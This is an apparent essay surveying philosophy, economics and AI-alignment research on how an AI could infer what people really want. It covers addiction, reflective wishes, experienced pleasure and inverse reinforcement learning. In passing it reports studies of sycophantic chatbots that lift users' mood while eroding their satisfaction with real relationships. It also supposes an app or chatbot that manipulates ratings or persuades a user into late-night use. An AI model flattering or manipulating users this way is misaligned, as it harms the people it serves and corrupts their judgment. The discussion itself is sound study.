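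Bernheim and Rangel think that an addict has one set of preferences and a faulty forecast, rather than two selves with different preferences. They compare him to American visitors in London who look left, step into the road, and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit. Economists can still learn what people want from their choices, but should leave out those that a malfunction produced, an approach Bernheim and Rangel call "selectively revealed preference". Researchers have since applied a similar distinction to online media. The app user's late session is evidence of what she wants if she decided at lunch to stay up for a friend's live broadcast, but it may not be if a lit screen set it off.

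The two kinds of session are hard to tell apart because they look the same in the app's records. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can never prove a mistake, because an economist can always assume that the person's tastes changed with the circumstances. Proof has to come from other evidence, such as brain research. They suggest that levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, might one day help identify unreliable choices.

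Bernheim later proposed a narrower test. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), he questions people's judgments only when research shows that they misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes. The visitors to London clearly meet this test. The man who rushed out for heroin is a harder case, because he knew how it would end, even if his dopamine system forecast something better.

A critic might say that the hot mode reveals a real but brief preference. Bernheim and Rangel show that even then, the cold preferences prevail if an economist weights each set of preferences by how long it lasts. Two five-minute hot spells take up less than 1 percent of a day, even if both end in drug use. But duration is a questionable measure of importance, since few people would ignore five minutes of agony because it was short.

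The policy advice also differs from that of Gruber and Kőszegi, who favor a higher cigarette tax. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a tax mostly affects people in the cold mode, who may have good reasons to use, and does little to stop anyone in the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel prefer measures that stop sudden use but allow planned use, such as a prescription that a pharmacy fills only the next day. A feed could work the same way, opening after 11 p.m. only if the user had asked for it that morning.

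### A hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser, who then led an AI research group called the Singularity Institute, suggested in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (2012) that the split between the model-based (planning), model-free (habit) and Pavlovian (cue-driven) systems might help an AI work out what people value. People's choices are often too inconsistent for a single utility function to describe, and he proposed that this might be because all three systems contribute to choice. If the model-based system has a consistent utility function of its own, the other two could be obscuring it. He thought that, on reflection, he might accept an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as his real values and reject the output of the other two, which he called "dumb systems" that evolved because they take less computation. An AI could then extrapolate the model-based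 preferences and discard the rest. He offered this as a first impression, and said that nobody yet knew whether the model-based system has a coherent utility function.

Muehlhauser hoped this might help with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

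The same post reports that Yudkowsky was suspicious of the idea because it would make the problem so much easier. He imagined someone keeping only the coherent part, then discovering that love and friendship had been in the other two systems. This is a serious possibility. A father who gets up when his baby cries at three in the morning usually hasn't compared the outcomes of getting up and staying in bed. If an AI treated his response as noise, it might discard something he cares about more than most of his plans.

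A reader of Muehlhauser's post asked where the model-based planning system gets its ultimate goals. Another commenter suggested that value originates in hard-wired reactions and that the planning system only learns to predict it. If so, the planning system would have no goals without the other systems. The post also quotes a chapter by Peter Dayan saying that all three systems can share a single utility function and still make different choices, which extends Daw and colleagues' point about planning and habit. Conflict between the systems therefore doesn't show that the planning system has values of its own.

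### Planning without reflection

Muehlhauser's proposal combines the claim that reflection has authority with the claim that reflection happens in the model-based system. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, because people can plan in service of an addiction and can endorse their habits. Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason extremely well without ever asking whether he wants the desires he has. He also says that some people who want to be kind are kind without planning or effort.

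In his own essay in the collection, Watson contrasts two ideas of reason that help explain the difference. David Hume thought people use reason to work out what is true and how likely each outcome is, but not to judge the value of those outcomes. Plato thought they also use it to judge what is worth having.

The planner in the computational models is much closer to Hume's idea of reason. Suppose the app user values a late session at 5 and the bad morning after it at −8. A planner that adds these up gets −3 and selects sleep. If she values the bad morning at only −3, the total is 2 and the same planner selects the app. Both choices are correct given the values she started with. When she reflects, she is asking how much the morning should matter to her, and a better search through the possible outcomes will not answer that. The boundary between the systems is also less clear than Muehlhauser's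 proposal requires. The rats approached a lever linked to salt once they craved salt, which suggests that even an automatic pull can draw on a model of the outcome.

The reflective wish may still deserve authority, but an AI cannot find it simply by isolating one of the brain's systems. It has to ask the person, or infer the wish from what she says and does.

### Why a wish about a desire should win

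Watson objects that higher-order desires are simply more desires, and that being about another desire gives them no special authority. The app user wants to be moved by her desire for sleep, but she might also dislike being so strict with herself. That would be a desire about her second-order desire, and she could have a desire about that one too. If each desire gets its authority from the one above it, the series never ends.

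Frankfurt replies that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by committing himself decisively to a desire. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work has already settled whether he wants to want this, and the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. This explains why people stop asking what they want to want, but not why their commitment should have authority, since someone could be equally decisive because he was tired of thinking about it or because someone had indoctrinated him.

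Watson's own answer is that people value some things and merely want others. To value something is to judge it worth having or doing, and a person can fail to do what she values because a stronger desire moves her. On this account, the noon request has authority because it expresses the user's judgment that her sleep is worth more than the feed, not because it is a desire about another desire.

This seems a better basis for siding with the wish she expresses at noon, but it makes the wish's authority depend on how good her judgment is. If coffee is keeping her awake and she wrongly blames the scrolling, her request has less force than it seemed to. An AI that noticed this should tell her before helping her enforce the lock.

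### When the considered judgment is wrong

Sometimes a person's considered judgment is worse than the impulse that overrides it. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated. The work doesn't use her talents, and the people who are happy there are very different from her. Her feelings are a response to these good reasons to leave, but she has never put them together and still believes she should stay. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself lazy and irrational. Arpaly argues that Emily acts more rationally by quitting than she would have by following her judgment.

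Arpaly also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but finds he can't. An AI that helped Huck keep to his principles would have helped return Jim to slavery.

A defender of the reflective wish can reply that Emily had not reflected enough, and that with more thought she would have wanted to leave. That is probably true, but the AI would then be acting on its prediction of what Emily would say after more thought, instead of on what she says. She would find this harder to correct than a mishearing, because the AI would be claiming to know what she would think if she were wiser. A more cautious AI would tell Emily that she has seemed unhappy in the laboratory for a year and ask her again what she wants.

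The app user could be in a similar position. She may consider her late sessions wasted time, even though that is when she talks to friends in another time zone. If an AI pointed this out, she might ask for a lock on the feed but not on her messages. Her repeated failure to stay off the app fits two explanations. She may be responding to something her judgment has missed, as Emily was, or the app's pull may have grown while she enjoys it less, as incentive sensitization theory describes for drugs.

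### Wishes that come from other people

Concern for what others think may also lead people to say they want to quit. A patient who sees that his doctor hopes he will stop drinking might say that he wants to. If he does not mean it, he has no such second-order volition, and an AI that acts on his words has misunderstood him. Asking him again in private might reveal the error.

A sincere wish that comes from shame is a harder case for this view. Frankfurt does not restrict why people form second-order volitions, and says they may do so capriciously or without serious thought. Bernheim and Rangel mention that psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder until relatively recently. A gay man at that time could have sincerely wanted not to desire men, which would have put him in the same position as the unwilling addict. An AI that served his reflective wish would have helped him fight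 a desire he had no good reason to be ashamed of. Drug use also carries a stigma, and some users who want to quit might be content to continue if others judged them less harshly.

Bernheim and Rangel see a related political danger. If a government can overrule people's choices in the name of their "true" preferences, it can condemn almost any way of life, including what people read or which religion they follow. They therefore ask for strong scientific evidence before anyone sets a choice aside. They think medicine has mostly met this standard in deciding what counts as a mental illness, despite some dubious decisions. Still, the doctors of the man in the example would have sided with his shame.

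Other people can also make someone content with a desire. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, a state conditions people to love the lives it assigns them, and Watson asks whether these people might have exactly the will they want. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom another person has deliberately made an addict, and says that the addict and that person may both be fully responsible for the drug use. Suppose a chatbot spends months persuading the app user that staying up late is part of who she is. If it succeeds, she becomes a willing user, and on Frankfurt's account alone the chatbot now serves her by keeping her up.

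A defender of this view can require that the person would keep the wish after learning how she came to have it. The user's wish to sleep would probably pass this test, and the gay man's wish to change might well fail it. A wish instilled by thorough indoctrination could still pass, because people can come to approve of the process that shaped them. A designer can at least refuse to count a user's approval as a success when the system itself has worked to produce it.

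### Looking for a rational person inside

Any proposal for correcting people's choices needs some idea of what they would choose without their mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who attempt such corrections picture a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, removing the shell's distortions would reveal a complete and consistent set of preferences. Infante and colleagues see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

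They imagine a man called Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever item is more prominent, so removing all of Joe's mistakes would not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit.

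An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, described by Infante and colleagues, raises a similar doubt about the noon request. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Even a week ahead, their choices were influenced by how they felt when they made them. The app user's noon request may likewise depend on how tired she is at noon, but that alone doesn't show whether her preference at noon or at 11:30 is closer to what she really wants.

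Infante and colleagues say that a two-mode model is perhaps reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, but they are more skeptical when economists apply it to everyday inconsistencies. Treating addiction differently makes sense because applying the model to an unwilling addict requires only that he have a settled view about his desire for the drug, not a complete set of hidden preferences. The app user has a similar view, since she has asked the app to keep her out, whereas Joe has no view about whether the display should influence him.

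The criticism therefore counts heavily against an AI that tries to calculate what an ideally rational version of the user would watch, read and buy, but much less against one that keeps a lock she asked for, especially if she asks for it again when she is well rested. Infante and colleagues also accept that a doctor or other adviser may need to resolve inconsistencies in a client's preferences to make a decision, as long as nobody claims that the client had the resulting preferences all along. Where the user's requests are vague, an AI could similarly choose a workable setting, tell her that it is a guess, and let her change it the next day.

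## The view that pleasure or wellbeing should decide

The app user's request at noon and her choice at 11:30 p.m. are both evidence of what she wants. A designer could instead consider how the app affects her pleasure or wellbeing. If the late session brings her no pleasure, the designer could give no weight to the urge that led to it, even though she acted on that urge and even if she would say she wanted to be there.

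The split between "wanting" and "liking" is the main reason to take this view seriously, because it means people can pursue something intensely and gain almost nothing from getting it. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, mention crack cocaine users who scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine. Helping them find more granules would do them no good. A pleasure standard could also guide an AI that serves Frankfurt's wanton, who has no considered view of her own desires, because the standard doesn't require one.

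### Giving more weight to "liking"

Kaj Sotala applied the idea to AI in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). A value learner is a hypothetical AI that would learn what humans value and act on it. Sotala argues that the standard concept of preference can't be used to define what it should learn. Like revealed preference, that concept is based only on which option a person chooses and leaves out everything that happens inside the person.

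Inner conflict is one of the things left out. Sotala gives the example of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He adds a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds who understand the rule still often point at the tray with five treats, and so end up with two. Someone who inferred their preferences from their pointing would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

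Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with reward and that now carry a good or bad feeling of their own. Someone who has had many happy evenings with friends may come to value friendship for its own sake. A value learner would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use the map to rank possible outcomes.

Sotala accepts that "liking" may not capture everything that drives choice, because people can "want" things without "liking" them. He concentrates on it anyway because he suspects that the values that truly matter to people involve "liking", while "wanting" alone may be closer to an undesired compulsion. He calls this only a "preliminary conjecture" that needs further investigation. He also admits that his framework does not fully explain inner conflict. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a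 bad feeling about being a drug user, but it can't account for why the addict keeps using.

Another gap in the proposal is that the feeling someone gets from the idea of a thing can differ from "liking" the thing when it comes. The app user may feel pleasure at the thought of an hour on the feed and then be bored by it. To learn whether she enjoys the hour, an AI would need some measure of how she feels during it.

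### Utility as choice and utility as experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

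*Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a paper on heroin and cocaine, matches experienced utility with "liking" and decision utility with "wanting". The match is loose because planning and habit also affect choices, so "wanting" is only one part of decision utility.

Kahneman and colleagues show that, under a few conditions, the experienced utility of a whole stretch of time is a sum over its moments:

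total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is how the person feels at time t, with zero meaning neither good nor bad, and v converts those ratings to a scale on which they can be added. The conditions are that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that feeling better at any moment never lowers the total, and that replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. Suppose each of the user's forty minutes on the app, which the app logs, feels like +3, and each minute of three hours the next morning, which it doesn't log, feels like −1. Adding these ratings without converting them by v gives 120 − 180 = −60.

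This sum doesn't depend on when anyone works it out. Kahneman and colleagues count every moment equally, without the extra weight that Gruber and Kőszegi's smoker gives to the present. A designer who adopts this measure therefore doesn't have to choose between what the user wants at noon and what she wants at 11:30.

Their measure also gives a reason to doubt people's endorsement of their own addictions. Suppose a drug gives an hour at +9 and then thirty hours at −1, for a total of −21. People tend to judge a past episode by the average of its most intense moment and its end, largely ignoring how long it lasted, and by that rule the drug scores (9 − 1)/2 = +4. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments behind the rule didn't mix pleasant and unpleasant moments, but Kahneman and colleagues suspect that neglect of duration plays a part when addicts do not regret their addiction. If so,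 Frankfurt's willing addict might approve of his life partly because he misremembers it.

Kahneman and colleagues' analysis applies where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that experience is a relevant standard. They do not claim that pleasure is all that matters. They also say their findings are no argument for paternalism, since freedom and the risk of abuse are still reasons to leave people alone.

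### Ratings that disagree

An app could ask a user how she feels at random moments, ask the next day whether the session was worth it, or give her a wellbeing questionnaire each month, and the results may differ.

Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one. Most of the participants felt their pain ease during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. They therefore remembered the longer trial as milder, even though that trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more. An app could exploit the same effect by ending each session on its best video, which would improve next-day ratings without improving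 the session much.

A next-day rating can also be better informed. By morning the app user knows how badly she slept, which she could not have reported at 11:45. If she rated the session highly at the time and poorly the next day, she may be misremembering it, or she may have learned what harm it did.

Ratings in the moment have problems too. Berridge and colleagues note that introspection can confuse people about how much they like something, and that "liking" reactions can occur without conscious pleasure, for instance when a smiling face is shown too briefly to notice. It isn't obvious that unfelt pleasure should count.

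People's forecasts of how they will feel may be even less accurate. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* that people underestimate how far they will adapt to a change and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. When the app user thinks about her phone at noon, she may overestimate how much happier she would be without it. Kahneman and Sugden consider a compromise, the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how each one felt.

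### The smoker who enjoys every cigarette

A smoker can enjoy every cigarette and still sincerely wish to quit. According to the review *Tobacco smoking*, about half of smokers give enjoyment as a reason for smoking. Smokers who enjoy smoking are less likely to try to stop, but no less likely to succeed when they do try.

An AI that rated each cigarette by the pleasure it gave would help this man smoke, but one that measured his pleasure over a longer period might not. *The smoking toolkit study*, which describes a national survey in England, reports that ex-smokers overwhelmingly say they are happier than when they smoked. They may be the people who were best suited to quitting, and they are judging their smoking years from memory. But if he would also be happier after quitting, his case is an objection only to measuring pleasure one cigarette at a time.

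Now suppose that he is 85, that quitting would do little for his health, and that he would miss smoking for the rest of his life. He still wants to stop, because he hates depending on anything. He would have more pleasure if he kept smoking, by any measure and over any period. If an AI should still help him quit, something besides pleasure matters.

*Why Don't More Smokers Switch to Using E-Cigarettes* describes a survey of 650 people in contact with Forest, a British group that campaigns for smokers. About 95 percent said they smoked for enjoyment, and 77 percent expected to go on smoking well into the future. Many of them probably enjoy their cigarettes as much as the 85-year-old does, so a pleasure standard treats him the same as these contented smokers, even though he wants help.

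Enjoyment is also common among people whose use is a problem. *Using Mobile Technology to Study Episodes of Alcohol Self-Administration in Daily Life* (Fridberg, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which drinkers answered questions on their phones over three hours of real drinking. Regular binge drinkers and people with moderate to severe alcohol use disorder reported both liking the alcohol more and wanting more of it than lighter drinkers did.

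Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, found something similar with TikTok. They had people choose whether to exert effort to earn time on the app. The 122 participants who said they felt addicted to TikTok enjoyed it more than the 113 who said they did not, but showed no clear sign of "wanting" it more.

Both comparisons are between different people, so they can't rule out that each person's own enjoyment has fallen over the years. Still, a rule that discounts only use that people don't enjoy would miss many of the people who feel trapped.

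### Work that is rarely fun

The rule can also discount too many preferences. Suppose a researcher spends six years recording the grammar of a dying language. Most days are tedious, and her ratings of how she feels in the moment are low. Even counting the satisfaction of finishing, an easier job would have given her more pleasure. She knows this and would still choose the project again. Similarly, a parent who sits up all night with a sick child isn't enjoying it, but would be appalled if an AI suggested watching a film instead.

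These cases count against pleasure as the standard, whatever period it is measured over. There is also a practical danger that a system that compares effort with enjoyment will confuse the researcher with a compulsive gambler, since both keep doing something that gives them little pleasure.

Sotala has a partial answer. The thought of the language surviving may make the researcher feel good, which by his definition would make its survival one of her values, even if the work is dull. But how she feels about the idea of her work is closer to a considered judgment than to the pleasure of doing it, so this answer supports her work by moving toward the view that her reflective wishes should decide.

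Sotala similarly suggests that an AI that could maximize someone's reward by rewriting her mind should first check whether she would approve, given her present values. If she would not, the AI must not do it, however good she would feel afterward.

### Good sessions and a worse month

Some uses of AI improve a person's mood each time but leave her worse off over weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with either a sycophantic chatbot, which actively affirmed their views, or a neutral one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood after their conversations. But they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with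 other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

The difference in satisfaction is small and concerns only one part of life. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) likewise reports that companion AI lifted users' mood but had no lasting benefit for their wellbeing. Users' immediate approval can mislead in the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when a conversation risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their values. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written for them.

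These problems come from measuring pleasure over too short a period, not from using pleasure as the standard. Someone who cared only about feeling good would also want to avoid a habit that felt good for ten minutes but made the rest of the month worse.

A longer period makes it harder to tell what the chatbot caused, because a month's mood also depends on work, health and the weather. Ibrahim and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.19 points because they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different conditions. A company could run similar trials to learn how its product affects users on average, but it could not tell whether the chatbot had caused one user's bad month.

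### Someone has to say what wellbeing is

A defender of this view can reply to the researcher and the 85-year-old that wellbeing includes more than pleasure. Sotala mentions a psychological theory that people have basic needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (connection with others). The researcher's project exercises her competence, and quitting would give the smoker more autonomy. If those count as parts of a good life, an AI that aims at wellbeing can support both the project and quitting.

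The reply works, but someone must then decide what belongs on the list and how much each item weighs. If the app user's late sessions keep her close to friends abroad but cost her an hour's sleep, measuring both effects won't settle which matters more. Questionnaires have such decisions built into them. The companion AI trial used four scales, which covered social connectedness, loneliness, depression and anxiety, and general wellbeing. A man who likes living alone and sees almost nobody could score badly on social connectedness and well on the other three, and an AI that tried to raise his lowest score would keep urging him to make friends.

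A company that profits from longer sessions has a reason to favor the items on the list that its product improves. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and warn that an AI that substitutes its judgment for the user's risks disempowering her, even if the intentions behind it are good.

The user could set the weights herself, deciding, for example, that sleep matters more to her than the feed but less than a friend in trouble. But then her considered judgment defines her wellbeing, and the weights are open to all the same problems as her reflective wishes. If shame leads her to count every idle hour as a loss, the AI will treat her idle hours as bad for her.

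## The view that there is no single preference to find

Some researchers doubt that examining a person's choices, reflective wishes or wellbeing is enough to find what that person wants. Their most precise argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses someone's behavior to infer a reward function, a set of numbers for how much the person values each action in each situation. Such programs usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors. But an addicted person may err in the same direction every time, so a program that serves him has to infer both what he values and how he errs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that a program cannot separate the two from behavior alone.

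### One smoker, three readings

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into actions. It contains all of his good sense and all of his biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the resulting behavior, then

p(R) = π

Here π specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. Even if the observer knows all of π, as Armstrong and Mindermann suppose, they can't recover the reward function R from it. Any proposed reward function is consistent with π when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always follows π.

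Suppose a man smokes on bad evenings, never smokes on good ones, and joins a quitting program each January. Let not smoking and not joining each have a reward of 0. At least three combinations of reward and planner then produce exactly what he does:

| Reading | Reward for smoking on a bad evening | Reward for smoking on a good evening | Reward for joining in January | How he chooses | What an AI serving this reward would do |
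|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, values both | +1 | −1 | +1 | Takes the higher reward | Bring him cigarettes on bad evenings and enroll him in January |
| Misled by cues, values abstinence | −1 | −1 | +1 | Takes the higher reward, except that stress makes him smoke | Keep cigarettes away from him and enroll him in January |
| Anti-rational, reward reversed | −1 | +1 | −1 | Takes the lower reward | Keep cigarettes away on bad evenings, offer them on good ones, and keep him out of the program |

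Watching him for longer doesn't help. If he buys nicotine patches, an observer who thinks he is rational will conclude that he values them, and one who thinks he is anti-rational will conclude that he hates them. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also behavior. If he says he wants to quit, the second observer will count that as another act against his own interests.

The AI could therefore do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without further assumptions, whatever the AI does could fall short of the best option by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

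### Why simplicity does not pick out the right reading

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the rule doesn't exclude the anti-rational reading, even though it looks contrived, because the anti-rational smoker is about as simple as the rational one. The instruction "take the lower reward" is as short as "take the higher reward", and the rewards differ only in their signs.

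The simplest combinations are even stranger. In one, the man values nothing and just does what he does. In another, he receives a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does and 0 for anything else, so he always gets the maximum reward. The second is revealed preference without any limits, and a system that counts every session as a benefit to the user assumes something close to it. Both take barely more code to describe than the behavior itself, and no combination can take much less.

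The reading that most people would accept has to include more, because it must specify which acts are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what these people valued would have to include the size of that difference. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgments sometimes change. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable reading is therefore much longer than the shortest possible one, in which case a preference for simplicity would lead an AI away from it.

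### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the conjecture. He accepts that the strange combinations are simple. But he thinks Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to believe only that the reasonable reading is complex, when they need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the man's behavior. That program may be very long, since brains are messy. If it works by running the man's values through his biases, the reasonable reading is the shortest one, and the strange ones are slightly longer because they have to be built from it.

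Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much, because a similar argument could be made about physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could instead propose a universe that starts empty and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics.

Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which is like working out what the smoker will do. Dividing his behavior into values and mistakes is a further step. This answer seems right for the reversed reward. A physicist who puts two canceling minus signs into a law will still make correct predictions and lose nothing. An AI that gets both signs wrong will also predict the smoker perfectly, but it will then keep him out of his program. Kokotajlo's objection to the conjecture still stands, however, because nobody has shown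 that the reasonable reading is longer than the shortest computer program.

Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor is not enough to identify a person's preferences. He expects the simplest account of a person's behavior to have many components, so people would argue about which ones an AI should be faithful to and which it should improve on. Planning, habit and responses to cues could be such components. Simplicity can also favor a cynical reading. Kokotajlo imagines someone who gives little to the poor but does so conspicuously. The simplest explanation is that this person wants to be seen to care. By the same reasoning, a man who joins a quit-smoking program every January and is smoking again by spring may only want to be seen trying.

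### Assuming a particular bias

Another response is to assume from the start how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. Like the smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's model, such a person can plan one thing and then do another.

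This bias could produce everything the smoker does, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose k = 1, with delays measured in days. A cigarette gives him 4 units of immediate relief on a bad evening and 2 on a good one, and not smoking gives him 10 units of benefit two days later. At the moment of choice, abstaining is worth 10/3, or about 3.3, so he smokes on bad evenings but not on good ones. In January, when he thinks about a bad evening 30 days away, the cigarette is worth 4/31, about 0.13, and abstaining is worth 10/33, about 0.30, so he joins the program.

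Evans and colleagues tested the approach on a map with a vegetarian café and two donut shops. A naive planner takes the short route to the café without foreseeing the temptation on the way, and ends up in a donut shop. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Their program considered many combinations of values, beliefs and impatience, and favored those that made the observed routes likely. In one case, someone went to the donut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. Without the assumption about discounting, it inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the café as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54 percent, give or take 7 points, picked the café as the person's preference, so they may have been evenly split.

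Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what a person values or what counts as rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. Evans and colleagues assume that their list of errors includes the ones people systematically make, and that what people value is the amount before discounting. The second assumption favors the smoker's January self. Someone else could accept the same numbers and conclude that the smoker simply cares more about relief tonight than about his health in two days.

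Even a correct assumption about the bias may not be enough to infer what is best for someone. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behavior of hyperbolic discounters generally does not reveal enough about their rewards to identify their best course of action.

The choice of assumption can also settle the question of addiction in advance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies observers who watch someone still learning what is good for them. If the learner's average loss per choice shrinks toward zero, an observer can do well by predicting that whatever the learner last did in a situation is best there, although the observer can't learn how much better it is than the alternatives. Suppose the smoker is a learner of this kind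 and has smoked on bad evenings for twenty years. It follows that smoking on bad evenings suits him, so a designer who starts from this assumption will never find a lasting addiction.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thinking power. Many apparent biases would then be reasonable shortcuts, such as relying on a habit to avoid the effort of planning. This assumption excludes the anti-rational smoker. It also gives more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation, which favors the app user's request at noon. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues openly treat this as a normative advantage, since the assumption is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures.

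### Would a brain scan settle it?

Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would help only if someone also supplied a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside a person's head does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But they would have to know what each part of the algorithm stood for, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

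*Learning human preferences*, a post that builds on this work, distinguishes knowing how a mechanism works from knowing which parts of it are beliefs and which are preferences. The same mechanism can fit different ways of labeling its parts. A commenter added that a preference might be something onlookers infer from the parts rather than a part itself.

If a scan showed a burst of activity in the smoker's dopamine system when he comes home stressed, that would be evidence against the idea that he calmly weighs whether to smoke. But a designer would still have to decide whether the burst interferes with what he values or is part of it. Bernheim and Rangel would call it a faulty forecast, while Yudkowsky's worry about discarding love and friendship is a reason to hesitate before calling it an error. Brain data can thus reduce the number of plausible planners, but labelling the burst still requires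 a normative assumption.

The assumptions needed at that point may be modest. The post suggests, for example, that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each rule excludes some of the strange labelings. Another post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions can still lead to a reasonable reward function.

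### A person as a series of bargaining interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie offers a reason to doubt that the smoker has a single settled preference, even one that no record of his behavior reveals.

Ainslie (2006), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, treats hyperbolic discounting as the basic way that people and animals value the future, rather than as a flaw in a better-ordered self. Because of this discounting, different options are preferred at different times. The options compete for control of behavior, and the one preferred now has to forestall those that will be preferred later. Ainslie calls this "limited warfare among successive motivational states". He thinks the ego emerges from this competition without a separate faculty to govern it, much as order emerges in a market that nobody runs.

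Ainslie also questions whether cues mislead the smoker. A cue that regularly comes before a reward becomes predictable, so a smoker should learn what bad evenings do to him and allow for it. Many addicts do foresee their lapses and take precautions. Ainslie accepts that overwhelming appetites can arise suddenly, but not that they explain temporary changes of preference in general. Robinson and Berridge could reply that sensitization strengthens the pull even for someone who predicts it correctly.

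In Ainslie's account, willpower is a kind of bargain. The smoker comes to see tonight's choice as a precedent for later ones. Suppose he faces five bad evenings in a row and believes he will repeat tonight's choice on the other four. With the same numbers as before, smoking on all five is worth 4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 9.1. Abstaining on all five is worth 10 × (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7), or about 10.9. He therefore abstains, though he would have smoked if he had considered only tonight. The bargain is fragile because a single lapse gives him reason to expect more, and so less reason to hold out. It can also make people rigid, since any exception puts the whole series at risk.

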